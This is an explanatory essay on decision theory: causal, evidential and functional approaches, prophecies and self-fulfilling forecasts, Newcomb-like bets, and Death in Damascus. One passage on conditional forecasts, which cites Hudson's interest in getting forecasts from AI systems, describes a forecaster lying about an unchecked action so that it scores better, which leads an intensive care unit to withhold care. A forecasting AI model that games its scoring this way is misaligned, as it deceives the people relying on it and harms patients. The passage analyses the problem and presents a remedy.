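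The results also have limits. If another agent's behaviour jumps when your policy changes slightly, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about your location will make CDT accept the best policy. For example, a predictor might reward only people who are certain to pay, and treat a one-in-a-million chance of refusing like outright refusal. Cooper and colleagues also define the ex ante optimum evidentially, by what you should expect given that you follow a policy. A causal theorist who thinks that the predictor examined her DNA at birth wouldn't accept this standard.

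Some people doubt that the simulation argument applies to them. The 2026 critique of FDT says that you know you are not a simulated algorithm, because you are conscious and we can stipulate that the algorithm isn't. Defenders reply that if you could tell the difference, you might act on it, which would make the simulation a poor guide to what you do. But as MacAskill notes, a predictor needn't simulate you. It might know how you have acted before, or merely that Scots tend to take one box and the English two.

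You also have to care about the person outside the simulation. If you are the simulated one and want money only for yourself, the $10,000 is no use to you, because Omega gives it to someone else. Nesov's Omega is also completely honest. If that means it never says anything false even inside its own simulations, then hearing that the coin fell tails rules out your being in a simulation that it runs on heads. So an updating agent can pay on the grounds that it might be simulated only if Omega may say false things to the people it simulates. Otherwise, the agent knows that the coin fell tails and that paying will cost it $100.

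## If a prophecy is certain to come true, do your choices still matter?

Omega never tells you what it expects you to do, whereas a prophet tells you something about your future. Even if her prophecies always come true, your choices can still make a difference, because an event can be certain to happen without being certain to happen whatever you do. For example, a prophet who foresees that you will recover from an illness hasn't said that you would recover if you threw away your medicine.

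### The lazy argument

The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded in Athens around 300 BC, taught that everything happens by fate. Their critics answered with the lazy argument, which survives in a passage of Cicero that *The Lazy Argument* translates. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call one. One of these is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

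Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, replied that some fated events depend on other events, according to Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC). Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he can't have him without sleeping with a woman. In the same way, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover, because calling her is how you recover. Chrysippus allowed that some prophecies are simpler. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does.

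The argument misuses "whether or not". If you are going to recover, it is true that you will recover and either call a doctor or not call one. But the doctor is useless only if you would have recovered without her, and that doesn't follow from the fact that you will recover.

Cicero also describes a dispute about what is possible. The logician Diodorus held that nothing is possible unless it is true or will be true, which makes everything that happens unavoidable. Chrysippus thought that a jewel could break even if it never will, and that Cypselus didn't have to become ruler of Corinth even though Apollo's oracle had foretold it long before. Cicero thinks that people who say only that truths about the future can't turn false are explaining what words mean, and that free will is in danger only if they add an eternal chain of causes that compels us.

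It is harder for the Stoics to explain why you should deliberate about calling the doctor if fate also settles whether you call. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one ancient version of the lazy argument succeeds against them, although most of Alexander's other objections fail. A Stoic can at least reply that deliberating is one of the causes through which fate works. Someone who stops deliberating because she thinks it is pointless may go without a doctor as a result.

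### What counts as foreknowledge?

In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow uses "foreknowledge" only for knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events themselves. A time traveller who remembers tomorrow's weather has foreknowledge, but you don't if you know from past winters that it will snow in Toronto next winter. Gallow calls any source of foreknowledge "the oracle" and assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. His question arises even if you don't believe that oracles exist, as long as you take seriously the possibility that you are listening to one.

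Foreknowledge seems to pose a problem for CDT because a causal theorist normally holds the past fixed and lets the consequences vary. A prophecy is in the past but is about the consequences. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, thought such cases were much more problematic than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues that they raise no new problem for CDT.

In the simplest of his examples, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if it lands heads. The oracle tells you that it will land tails. If you evaluate the ticket using the coin's objective chance of heads, it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, so you buy a ticket that you know will lose. Gallow thinks the mistake lies in using the chance. Buying the ticket has no effect on the coin, so when you imagine buying it, you should hold the result of the toss fixed. The ticket then costs you $50 for nothing,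 and you should refuse it. (Others reach the same verdict by saying that the prophecy itself raises the chance of tails.)

In this example, the coin will land tails whether or not you bet. Difficulties arise when the foretold event depends on what you do.

### The time traveller's coin

Schwarz describes a bet of this kind in *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*. You can toss a fair coin and win $2 if it lands heads or lose $1 if it lands tails. A time traveller who has already seen the day's results tells you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. If you don't play, nobody tosses your coin.

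You seem to make a mistake whether you play or refuse. If you play, you can be confident that you will lose $1, so you would have done better to refuse. If you refuse, the time traveller's prophecy doesn't cover your coin, because it was about the coins that people will in fact toss. Had you tossed yours, it would have been as likely to land heads as tails, so playing would have been worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50.

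Let c be your probability that you will play. On several standard versions of CDT, playing is worth

c × (−1) + (1 − c) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 1.5c.

This is positive if c is below one third and negative if c is above it. The more confident you are that you will play, the worse playing looks. A causal theorist who calculates this way should therefore do whatever she thinks she won't do. An evidential theorist refuses whatever she expects to do, because given that she plays, she will lose $1. According to Schwarz, Lewis's version of CDT gives the same answer.

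Schwarz doesn't say who is right. If refusing is clearly rational, asking what would have happened is sometimes the wrong way to assess an option. If neither choice is rational, the case counts against EDT and Lewis's theory. He also doubts that anyone could tell you about the actual future without telling you something about the alternatives, because we judge what would have happened partly by how similar it is to what actually happened.

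Gallow discusses an almost identical bet and defends the unstable calculation. He asks you to imagine watching a friend choose. If she tosses the coin, she loses money she could have kept. If she doesn't, the prophecy was never about her coin, and she turns down a good bet. Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its advice changes as you start to follow it, but he points out that this can happen without a prophet, for example when Death has predicted which of two cities you will flee to and is waiting for you there.

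Still, everyone who plays the time traveller's game today loses a dollar, and everyone who refuses keeps it. Nobody will ever win the good bet that Gallow's friend turns down. This is a strong practical reason to refuse, though a causal theorist will reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that how other people fared doesn't show what your own act would cause.

### Do you still need armour?

Another of Gallow's examples adds probabilities to the lazy argument. You are a pauper who must fight a battle tomorrow. You have a 90 per cent chance of surviving with armour and 10 per cent without it, but armour would cost your life savings. The oracle tells you that you will survive. Should you still buy the armour?

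Suppose your life is worth 10 units and your savings 1. Before the prophecy, buying armour has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and not buying it has one of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Let c be your probability, after hearing the prophecy, that you will buy the armour.

If you are going to buy it, you will survive in armour, which is worth 10, while going without would have been worth only 2. If you aren't going to buy it, you will survive with your savings, which is worth 11, while buying armour would have been worth 9. For a causal theorist, the options are therefore worth

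buy: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

don't buy: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

Buying is better if c is above 0.2, so someone who expects to buy the armour should buy it, and someone who is fairly sure she won't should save her money. Gallow accepts these values, although he thinks it is a problem that the advice depends on what you expect to do. If you buy the armour and survive, it very probably saved your life, so it would be wrong to say you would have survived anyway.

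An evidential theorist refuses to buy the armour. Given the prophecy, she is certain to survive whatever she does, so armour would only cost her money. Among the futures consistent with the prophecy, she claims, those without armour are better. This looks like the lazy argument again, but she isn't claiming that the armour is useless.

Her reasoning makes her less likely to hear such good news in the first place. Suppose the oracle tells every pauper truthfully whether he will live or die. Nine in ten paupers who always buy armour will hear that they will live, compared with one in ten of those who never buy it. Judged by the prior, always buying is worth 9 and never buying is worth 2, as before. The prophecy doesn't protect anyone, and for most of those told they will live, survival depends on armour.

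### Should foreknowledge count differently?

Some philosophers think that a causal theorist should treat foreknowledge specially in her calculations. Gallow compares their proposals using a case about Christmas presents. You and your sister each have a wrapped gift. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either gift, and the oracle tells you that whichever gift you put it on contains the toy. You want the toy, so it is tempting to put the sticker on your own gift.

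Gallow says you have no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other, because it doesn't change what is inside. Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends causal graphs to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers, and under his rule you should put the sticker on your own gift. They disagree about the order of two steps. Suppose the toy was equally likely to be in either gift before the oracle spoke, and getting it is worth 1.

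- Under Hitchcock's rule, you first imagine putting the sticker on your own gift, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either. You then take the prophecy into account, and it follows that the toy is in yours. This option is worth 1. By the same steps, putting the sticker on your sister's gift is worth 0.
- Under ordinary CDT, you take the prophecy into account first. Either you will put the sticker on your gift and it contains the toy, or you will put it on your sister's and hers does. You then ask what would happen in each case if you moved the sticker. The toy would stay where it is, so both options are worth the same.

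Evidential theorists will like Hitchcock's answer. Gallow replies that someone who had looked inside the gifts would see no point in your paying $90 to put the sticker on your gift, whichever gift contained the toy. This is the well-informed friend argument from Newcomb's problem, and it won't persuade anyone who rejects it there. But a causal theorist who takes both boxes has little reason to care about the sticker.

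Hitchcock's rule treats a choice as an intervention from outside the normal order of causes. Schwarz objects to this kind of assumption in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. It is controversial whether people can make choices that earlier causes don't determine, and almost nobody thinks robots can, yet robots still face decisions.

Huw Price thinks these cases should change our view of causation. As Gallow's 2021 draft of *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes it, Price holds that you have causal control over past events that are correlated with your choice. If you put the sticker on your own gift, you cause Santa to have put the toy in it. On that view, a causal theorist can want good news from the oracle for the same reason an evidential theorist does. But it also implies that a sticker you use on Christmas Eve can affect what Santa did earlier, which most causal theorists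 would deny.

Reuben Stern proposes that you hold the prophecy fixed as you imagine each option. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening your lungs, and the oracle reports that a future medical test will show blackened lungs. Stern thinks you should smoke, because your lungs will blacken no matter what you do. Gallow denies that you know this. Suppose only smoking blackens lungs. If you smoke and die of cancer, the prophecy was true, but you would have lived if you hadn't smoked.

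Stern's rule also has trouble with an easy choice. You can have $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold this fixed while you imagine taking the $1, both options seem to leave you $100 richer, so the rule lets you take the $1. If the oracle says instead that you will take the $1, Gallow thinks you should still take the $100. If you do take the $1, you may have known you would, but it wasn't inevitable. If you had taken the $100, the oracle would either have said something else or have been wrong.

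### The Yankees bet

Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which good advice from an oracle seems to lead to a bad bet. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their games against the Red Sox, and you must bet on one of the two teams.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Red Sox | −1 | +2 | −0.7 |

You should clearly bet on the Yankees. But before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win your bet, though not which team will win.

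| Bet | After "you will win" | After "you will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Yankees | +1 | −2 |
| Red Sox | +2 | −1 |

Whether the oracle says you will win or lose, the Red Sox bet looks better by 1, because you would win 2 instead of 1 or lose 1 instead of 2. An evidential theorist therefore always bets on the Red Sox. Over a hundred games, she can expect to lose 70, while someone who ignores the oracle and bets on the Yankees can expect to gain 70.

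The second table leaves out how often you will hear each message. Someone who always bets on the Red Sox wins more each time she hears "you will win", but she hears it in only about ten games out of a hundred, while someone who always bets on the Yankees hears it in about ninety. The formula for the value of a policy accounts for this with a factor for the probability of each message under that policy.

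A causal theorist doesn't necessarily do better. Her bet doesn't affect the game, so she compares the two bets using her probability that the Yankees will win. Once she hears "you will win", this equals c, her probability that she will bet on the Yankees. Betting on them is then worth 3c − 2 and betting on the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3c, so she should bet on the Yankees if c is above two thirds. After "you will lose", the Yankees win only if she bets against them, so their probability of winning is 1 − c and betting on them is better only if c is below one third. The more she leans towards betting on the Yankees, the surer she becomes that they will lose, so she can go back and forth between the two bets indefinitely.

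Leong argues that the puzzle comes from reading too much into what the oracle says. Suppose the oracle knows that the Yankees will win and that you will bet on them if it tells you that you will win. It can then safely predict your win. It doesn't have to know or say what would happen if you bet on the Red Sox. Its statement has to be true only in the world where you hear it, but the second table also applies it to bets you won't make.

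Nesov replied that while you are deciding, you don't know which of the options you imagine is the one you will choose. You already suppose, for each option, that you choose it, and he thinks you may likewise have to suppose that the oracle is right each time. This is a fair account of how people use predictions, but it leads to the Red Sox bet unless you also consider how your way of betting affects which predictions you hear.

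### Which prophecies can a truthful prophet make?

Leong also noticed that the oracle sometimes can't say anything true. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and you will bet on the Red Sox if you hear "you will win" and on the Yankees if you hear "you will lose". Whichever message you hear, your reaction makes it false, so the oracle can avoid error only by keeping quiet.

A consistent announcement is a prophecy that still comes true after its hearer has reacted to it. Whether one exists depends on the hearer's policy. Suppose a prophet wants to tell you whether you will travel to Thebes tomorrow. You could respond in four ways.

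| Hearer | After "you will go" | After "you will stay" | Consistent announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the forecast and goes | Goes | Goes | "You will go" |
| Ignores the forecast and stays | Stays | Stays | "You will stay" |
| Fulfils the forecast | Goes | Stays | Both |
| Defies the forecast | Stays | Goes | Neither |

If someone ignores forecasts, the prophet can only report what he was going to do anyway. As Demski and Garrabrant observed of predictors, she can steer someone who fulfils forecasts, but she can't truthfully tell someone determined to defy them what he will do, however many options he has.

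The prophet may still know exactly what the defier will do, but she can't tell him before he acts. She can write it in a sealed letter, tell someone else, or tell him afterwards. She can also tell him about things his defiance won't affect, such as tomorrow's weather. So if you are sure that you are such a defier and that the prophet is never wrong, you can be sure she won't tell you beforehand what you will do. If she does, you were mistaken about her or about yourself.

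Wanting to defy a prophecy isn't enough to make it false. Apollo's oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He believes the king and queen of Corinth are his parents, so he stays away from Corinth. On the road, he kills a stranger, Laius, who is his real father, and he later marries Laius's widow, his mother. The announcement is consistent because Oedipus's response to hearing it fulfills it, even though he is trying to prevent it.

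Whether Oedipus killed his father still depended on what he did. If he had stayed in Corinth, or vowed never to fight an older man, he might have avoided it. The prophecy also depended on his ignorance. If the oracle had added that the man he would meet on the road was his father, Oedipus would presumably have let him pass. When someone would try to defy a prophecy, a prophet can sometimes tell him the truth only by leaving out the details he would need to prevent it. Cicero mentions a story in which an oracle warned King Philip to beware of a four-horse chariot, and the sword that killed him had one carved on its handle. Cicero treats such stories with suspicion, but they show how a vague prophecy can come true despite its hearer's precautions.

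In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares the city. If Jonah was making a plain forecast, it was false because the people heard it. A prophet who could say only true things would have had to keep quiet, and then the city might have fallen.

Oedipus's prophecy is self-fulfilling and Jonah's is self-defeating. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction self-fulfilling if announcing it makes the event more likely, and self-frustrating if announcing it makes the event less likely. The announcement doesn't have to guarantee the outcome. In one of his examples, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will choose by tossing coins, so Smith has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of winning. If an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, 18 more people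 will turn out for Jones, and his chance will rise above 99.9 per cent.

This makes it hard to tell whether someone has foreknowledge. Kopec also imagines an economist with worthless theories who predicts that a sound bank will collapse. Customers hear the prediction, rush to withdraw their savings, and ruin the bank. If the announcement alone was enough to ruin it, the collapse is no evidence for the economist's theories. A prophet could likewise build an excellent record by announcing things that people then make true.

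### Announcing a probability

A forecaster who gives probabilities has more ways to be accurate than one who can say only yes or no. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that people's reactions to an economic forecast needn't prevent it from being accurate, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(p) the probability that the event will happen once people have heard p. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

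At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement never makes the probability jump. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Because the difference changes without jumping as p rises from 0 to 1, it must equal zero for some p in that range, so f(p) = p there.

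Suppose a forecaster warns of a flu outbreak, and the higher the probability she announces, the more people get vaccinated. If f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, then announcing 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.32, and announcing 0.2 leaves it at 0.68. To find the accurate announcement, set

p = 0.8 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

No other number works. A forecaster who didn't know the formula could find it by trial and error, if people reacted the same way every year. If she first announced 0.8, she would observe a frequency of about 0.32. Announcing 0.32 the next year would lead to about 0.61, and announcing 0.61 would lead to about 0.44. Her errors would shrink each year, and her announcements would settle at 0.5.

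The theorem allows more than one accurate announcement. If depositors believe whatever they hear about their bank, both a very low and a very high probability of collapse may be fixed points. The forecaster then chooses between a bank that survives and one that fails. Either announcement would be accurate, so accuracy alone gives her no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

The theorem also fails when the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. For them, a forecast above 70 per cent makes the risk 20 per cent, and any other forecast makes it 90 per cent. No forecast is accurate, so the unit is in effect a defier. A forecaster who minimises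 the gap between her forecast and the actual risk will announce exactly 70 per cent, which leaves the patient without extra care and with the higher risk.

You could restore a fixed point by making the unit respond gradually. Suppose the chance of extra care rises evenly from zero to one as the predicted risk goes from 65 to 75 per cent. An announcement of about 68 per cent is then accurate, and roughly 31 per cent of these patients get extra care. But if the unit can treat all of them, it should ignore this accurate forecast, because extra care would bring the risk down to 20 per cent.

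### Forecasts for each option

A more useful forecaster would tell the unit that the patient's risk is 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without it. These are conditional forecasts, one for each action. The unit can act on them without making either false, because each assumes a particular action. Jonah's warning also makes more sense as a conditional forecast. If he meant that Nineveh would fall unless its people repented, their repentance didn't prove him wrong.

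Hudson, who is interested in getting forecasts from AI systems, explains a difficulty that Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. You can check only the forecast for the action you take, so a forecaster who wants a good score may lie about the other action to steer you towards the one whose result is easier to predict. Suppose action A gives a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome and action B gives a 25 per cent chance. You score the forecaster by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

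If she is honest, you choose A, and her expected score is ln 0.5, about −0.69. If she claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, you choose B. She told the truth about B, so her expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, about −0.56.

Her lie improves her score but leads you to choose a worse action. You never try A, so you don't find out that she lied. In the intensive care unit, she could say that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The unit would then withhold that care, and her forecast of a 90 per cent risk without it would prove correct.

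Hudson's remedy is to consult at least two forecasters and score each by how much better they do than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering you towards a predictable outcome, because the others can predict it just as easily. Hudson proves that, under a suitable rule for acting on the forecasts, you take the action you like best whenever no forecaster could score better by changing their forecasts. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do.

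An oracle that only sees the future may not be able to give conditional forecasts. Schwarz's time traveller knows how the day's coin tosses came out because he watched them, but he can't have watched a toss that never happened. To say how that coin would have landed, he would have to rely on how coins work, like anyone else, and could say only that the chance of heads was one half.

A true conditional forecast doesn't always tell you what your act would achieve. In the Christmas presents case, the oracle could truthfully say, "If you put the sticker on your own gift, you will find the toy in it." An evidential theorist would put the sticker on their own gift, while a causal theorist would object that the gifts are already wrapped, so the sticker can't change what is inside.

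## What should you do when told that you will die tomorrow?

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then recovers and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day, Death knocks on the door of the room where the man is hiding. The man says he thought Death would be looking for him in Damascus. Death replies that he was surprised to see the man there, because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

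Gibbard and Harper (1978) turned this story into a decision problem in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They cite a play by Somerset Maugham, which John O'Hara quoted at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra*, but they are sure the story is much older.

In Gibbard and Harper's problem, Death works from an appointment book that lists a time and a city for each person. The entries are made weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. You die if the book lists the city you are in at the appointed time, and otherwise you live. You know that you have an appointment tomorrow, but you don't know in which city.

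| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | You die | You live |
| Flee to Aleppo | You live | You die |

If Death's predictions are never wrong, his warning is a consistent announcement, since it comes true whichever city you choose. But one of the two cities is safe, and you would live if you went there, whereas Chrysippus's Socrates will die on the appointed day whatever he does.

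### Why causal decision theory wavers

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put numbers on the choice. Your life is worth $1,000 to you, fleeing costs $1, and Death is a perfect predictor who settled on a city yesterday. Let c be your probability that you will stay. Since Death has predicted you correctly, c is also your probability that he is in Damascus. Your choice can't move him, so for a causal theorist the options are worth

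stay: 1,000 × (1 − c)

flee: 1,000 × c − 1.

Each time you settle on a city, the other one looks better. Suppose you begin 90 per cent sure that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you should flee. But once you expect to flee, you should also expect Death to be in Aleppo. If your confidence that you will stay drops to 10 per cent, staying is worth $900 and fleeing $99, so you should stay.

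Acting on your first calculation would avoid the loop, but it could get you killed. *Death in Damascus*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a man who would normally have one chance in 10,000 of suddenly leaving for Aleppo. When Death speaks to him, he concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees, believing he has a 99.99 per cent chance of survival when his actual chance is zero.

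Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that CDT does not require you to act so hastily. He compares acting this way to a blackjack player asking for another card without looking at the one face down in front of her. She can work out the odds without looking, but she would be foolish to bet on them when she can easily look. Similarly, if you first calculate that you now prefer to flee, that preference is evidence about what you will do, and so about where Death is. Joyce holds that you should act only when your beliefs include all the easily available evidence about what your acts would cause.

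Joyce uses a model of deliberation from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. You work out the value of each act, become somewhat more confident that you will do the better one, and calculate again. One simple rule multiplies the probability of each act by its value divided by the average value of your acts, on a scale where the worst outcome counts as zero. With Soares and Levinstein's numbers, it gives:

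| Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.5025 | $497.51 | $501.49 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |

At 0.5005, the two cities look equally good, so you have no reason to revise your beliefs further. This equilibrium would be at exactly 0.5 if fleeing cost nothing.

### What to do at even odds

The equilibrium settles how likely you think you are to stay, but you still need to choose a city. Arntzenius, who devised the Yankees bet, developed a similar theory in *No Regrets* (2007). In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Harper (2022) quotes Arntzenius's tentative view that decision theory assesses only the probabilities you give to each act at the end of deliberation, not the act itself. For Arntzenius, making a "mixed decision" between the cities means having those probabilities.

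Joyce thinks that CDT does apply to acts here and permits all of them. You may stay, flee or toss a coin, because each has the same expected value once you take the evidence into account. In his earlier lecture slides, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), he says that the final probabilities measure how strongly you lean towards each act. You may believe that people with your motives stay about half the time and still simply pick a city.

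You could toss a coin, which would match your beliefs, but Harper reports an objection that Gibbard made to such advice in 1992. If you know you are going to toss a fair coin, each city looks equally good, so tossing looks no better than going straight to either one. Arbital points out that a causal theorist who wants to require the toss needs an extra rule. In any case, the toss won't save you if Death can foresee the result.

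Arntzenius and Joyce also disagree about regret. According to Arntzenius, a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. But in Damascus, you can foresee regret whatever you decide. If you decide to flee, you will believe that Death is in Aleppo and wish you had stayed, and if you decide to stay, you will wish you had fled. Arntzenius considers this instability a real problem for standard CDT and offers his own theory as a way to escape it.

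Joyce replies that expected regret matters only if it changes how good an act looks now. If an expert warns you that you will regret eating a certain pepper, you learn that the pepper is painfully hot, so eating it looks worse than before. But in Damascus you already know that you will regret whichever city you choose, and you don't yet know which choice would deserve the regret. If you can still change your mind, you haven't really decided, and your doubts will bring you back to the equilibrium. If you can't, you have to rely on the evidence you had before deciding.

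Joyce's main example is similar to Death in Damascus but asymmetric, and is adapted from a case by Andy Egan. You can shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people much more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. At first, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But leaning towards shooting is evidence that you have the lesion, and once your probability of having it reaches 0.25, shooting is worth 0, the same as not shooting. Joyce concludes that you may do either.

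Egan thinks shooting would plainly be irrational. Joyce suspects that people who agree with Egan give too much weight to the status quo. Joyce predicts that some would feel less comfortable holding their fire if the despot were on his way to murder ten people. Even if nearly everyone who shot had the lesion, he says, nearly everyone who held their fire would be passing up an excellent chance to hit the despot. His position is consistent, but it relies on comparing what people did with what they could have done, and everyone knows beforehand that those who shoot will nearly always miss.

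### The survival ticket

Arbital describes a bet that makes the equilibrium agent look irrational. As you choose a city, you can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if you survive. You therefore have four options, and the amounts below show only what you gain or lose on the ticket:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay without a ticket | Die | Live |
| Flee without a ticket | Live | Die |
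| Stay with a ticket | Die, −$1 | Live, +$10 |
| Flee with a ticket | Live, +$10 | Die, −$1 |

At even odds, the ticket adds 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50 to the value of either city. A causal theorist in equilibrium therefore buys one wherever she decides to go. Since Death has predicted her choice correctly, she dies and loses the dollar. Once she has chosen her city, she will think the ticket worthless, so the seller could buy it back for a cent and keep 99 cents.

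She would refuse the same ticket if the seller offered it separately. Buying it wouldn't affect which city she went to, so she would hold fixed that she and Death will be in the same place, just as Gallow holds fixed the result of a coin toss that the oracle has foretold. She buys the ticket when she chooses it together with a city because she then compares what each combination would cause. One of the two combinations with a ticket would leave her alive and $10 richer, though she can't tell which.

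Joyce's papers suggest how a causal theorist could defend the purchase. You have to assess your acts with the evidence you have before you choose, when you don't know where Death is. You will learn more by choosing, but you can't use what you learn to make that choice.

This defence is weaker for the ticket than for the choice of city. You can know that the ticket will lose before you know which city you will choose, because Death will be in whichever one you choose. A causal theorist can still answer that this is only about what your choice indicates, not what it would cause. Joyce thinks EDT goes wrong by counting what acts indicate about things you can't change. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for this reason can also accept losing the dollar.

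### The more comfortable city

An evidential theorist doesn't waver. She expects to die in Damascus if she stays and in Aleppo if she flees, so she chooses the city where her last day will be more pleasant. With Soares and Levinstein's numbers, staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so she stays. She also refuses the survival ticket.

She would reason in much the same way about a fallible Death who is equally reliable about both cities. If he predicts correctly with probability q, she has a 1 − q chance of surviving in either city, so she still chooses between them by comfort and cost. The ticket becomes worth buying only if her chance of survival is above 1/11, that is, if q is below about 0.91.

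Soares and Levinstein agree that you should stay, but for a different reason. Under FDT, if your decision procedure produced "flee", Death would have predicted Aleppo, so you would die there with a dollar less. If it produced "stay", you would die in Damascus and keep the dollar. Death needn't have examined your mind to predict this. He might just look you up in his book, as a later version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* points out, but the argument requires that the entry depend on how you decide.

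They also argue against CDT with a problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and someone offers you a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. If you buy it and flip it to choose your city, you have an even chance of surviving, so your expected payoff is 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If you don't buy it, you are certain to die.

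An equilibrium causal theorist doesn't buy the coin. She values it at $499 too, but when she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, she values going to each at $500, because she imagines going there while Death stays where he is. Soares and Levinstein's own theory recommends buying the coin, as does EDT, and they find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would turn it down.

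They acknowledge that some versions of CDT might also recommend the coin, so they add a harder case. You can now go to Aleppo for free, stay in Damascus, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
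| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than going to either city, so a causal theorist won't climb. She goes to one of the cities and gets nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT climb, die and get $500. The case vividly illustrates how following CDT can leave someone worse off, but it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so it is unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer.

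Soares and Levinstein also don't consistently judge a theory by how its followers fare. They object that in an extreme version of the despot case, causal theorists would sometimes shoot and would lose 7.5 on average. But in their own detailed version, FDT recommends shooting, and they excuse any losses as due to factors outside the theory's control.

### How does Death decide whom to warn?

In the Olympus case, Death fixes the day he will try to meet you, then predicts where you will be. How you choose determines where you die but not when, so you may as well be comfortable. In other cases, how you respond to a warning can affect how long you live.

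Arbital suggests asking how Death decides whom to speak to. He can't truthfully warn everyone who is about to die. Suppose a roof tile is going to kill you in Damascus tomorrow, but you would flee if he warned you, and nothing in Aleppo would harm you. His warning would then be false. He could follow either of two rules about such people:

- **Rule K.** Each day, Death checks whether you would die the next day if he warned you. If so, he warns you. If not, he keeps silent, even if you will then die unwarned.
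- **Rule L.** Death makes the same check and warns the same people. If a warning would save you, he keeps silent and spares you.

Suppose you live in Damascus. On any given day, the chance that something there would kill you is a = 1/10,000, and the chance that something in Aleppo would kill you if you went is b = 1/20,000. Both cities would be fatal on only about one day in 200 million, so we can ignore those days. You can adopt a policy of either staying or fleeing when warned.

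| | Only Damascus is fatal | Only Aleppo is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| You stay when warned, under either rule | Warned, and you die | Not warned, and you live |
| You flee when warned, under Rule K | Not warned, and you die | Warned, and you die |
| You flee when warned, under Rule L | Not warned, and Death spares you | Warned, and you die |

If you stay, your daily risk of death is therefore a under either rule. If you flee, it is a + b under Rule K, because the dangers in Damascus can still kill you and you have added those in Aleppo. Under Rule L, it is only b. If nothing else could kill you, you could expect to live for about 27 years by staying, or by fleeing, about 18 years under Rule K and 55 under Rule L.

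So if you know that Death follows Rule K, you should stay when he warns you. Under Rule L, you should go wherever you would be safest. Arbital suggests somewhere near the emergency room of a well-run hospital, under medical supervision. You still expect to die, because Death wouldn't have warned you if the hospital could save you. But if you are the kind of person who takes this precaution, Death has fewer opportunities to warn you.

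This applies the UDT formula, in which your policy affects the probability of each message. An evidential theorist who has already heard the warning ignores Death's rule, because she expects to die in either city whichever rule he follows. If she finds Aleppo more comfortable, she flees even under Rule K, and so runs the highest risk of all.

### If you don't know the rule

Let k be your probability that Death follows Rule K. The daily risk from fleeing is then

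k × (a + b) + (1 − k) × b = b + ka.

Fleeing is better when this is less than a, which means that

k < 1 − b/a.

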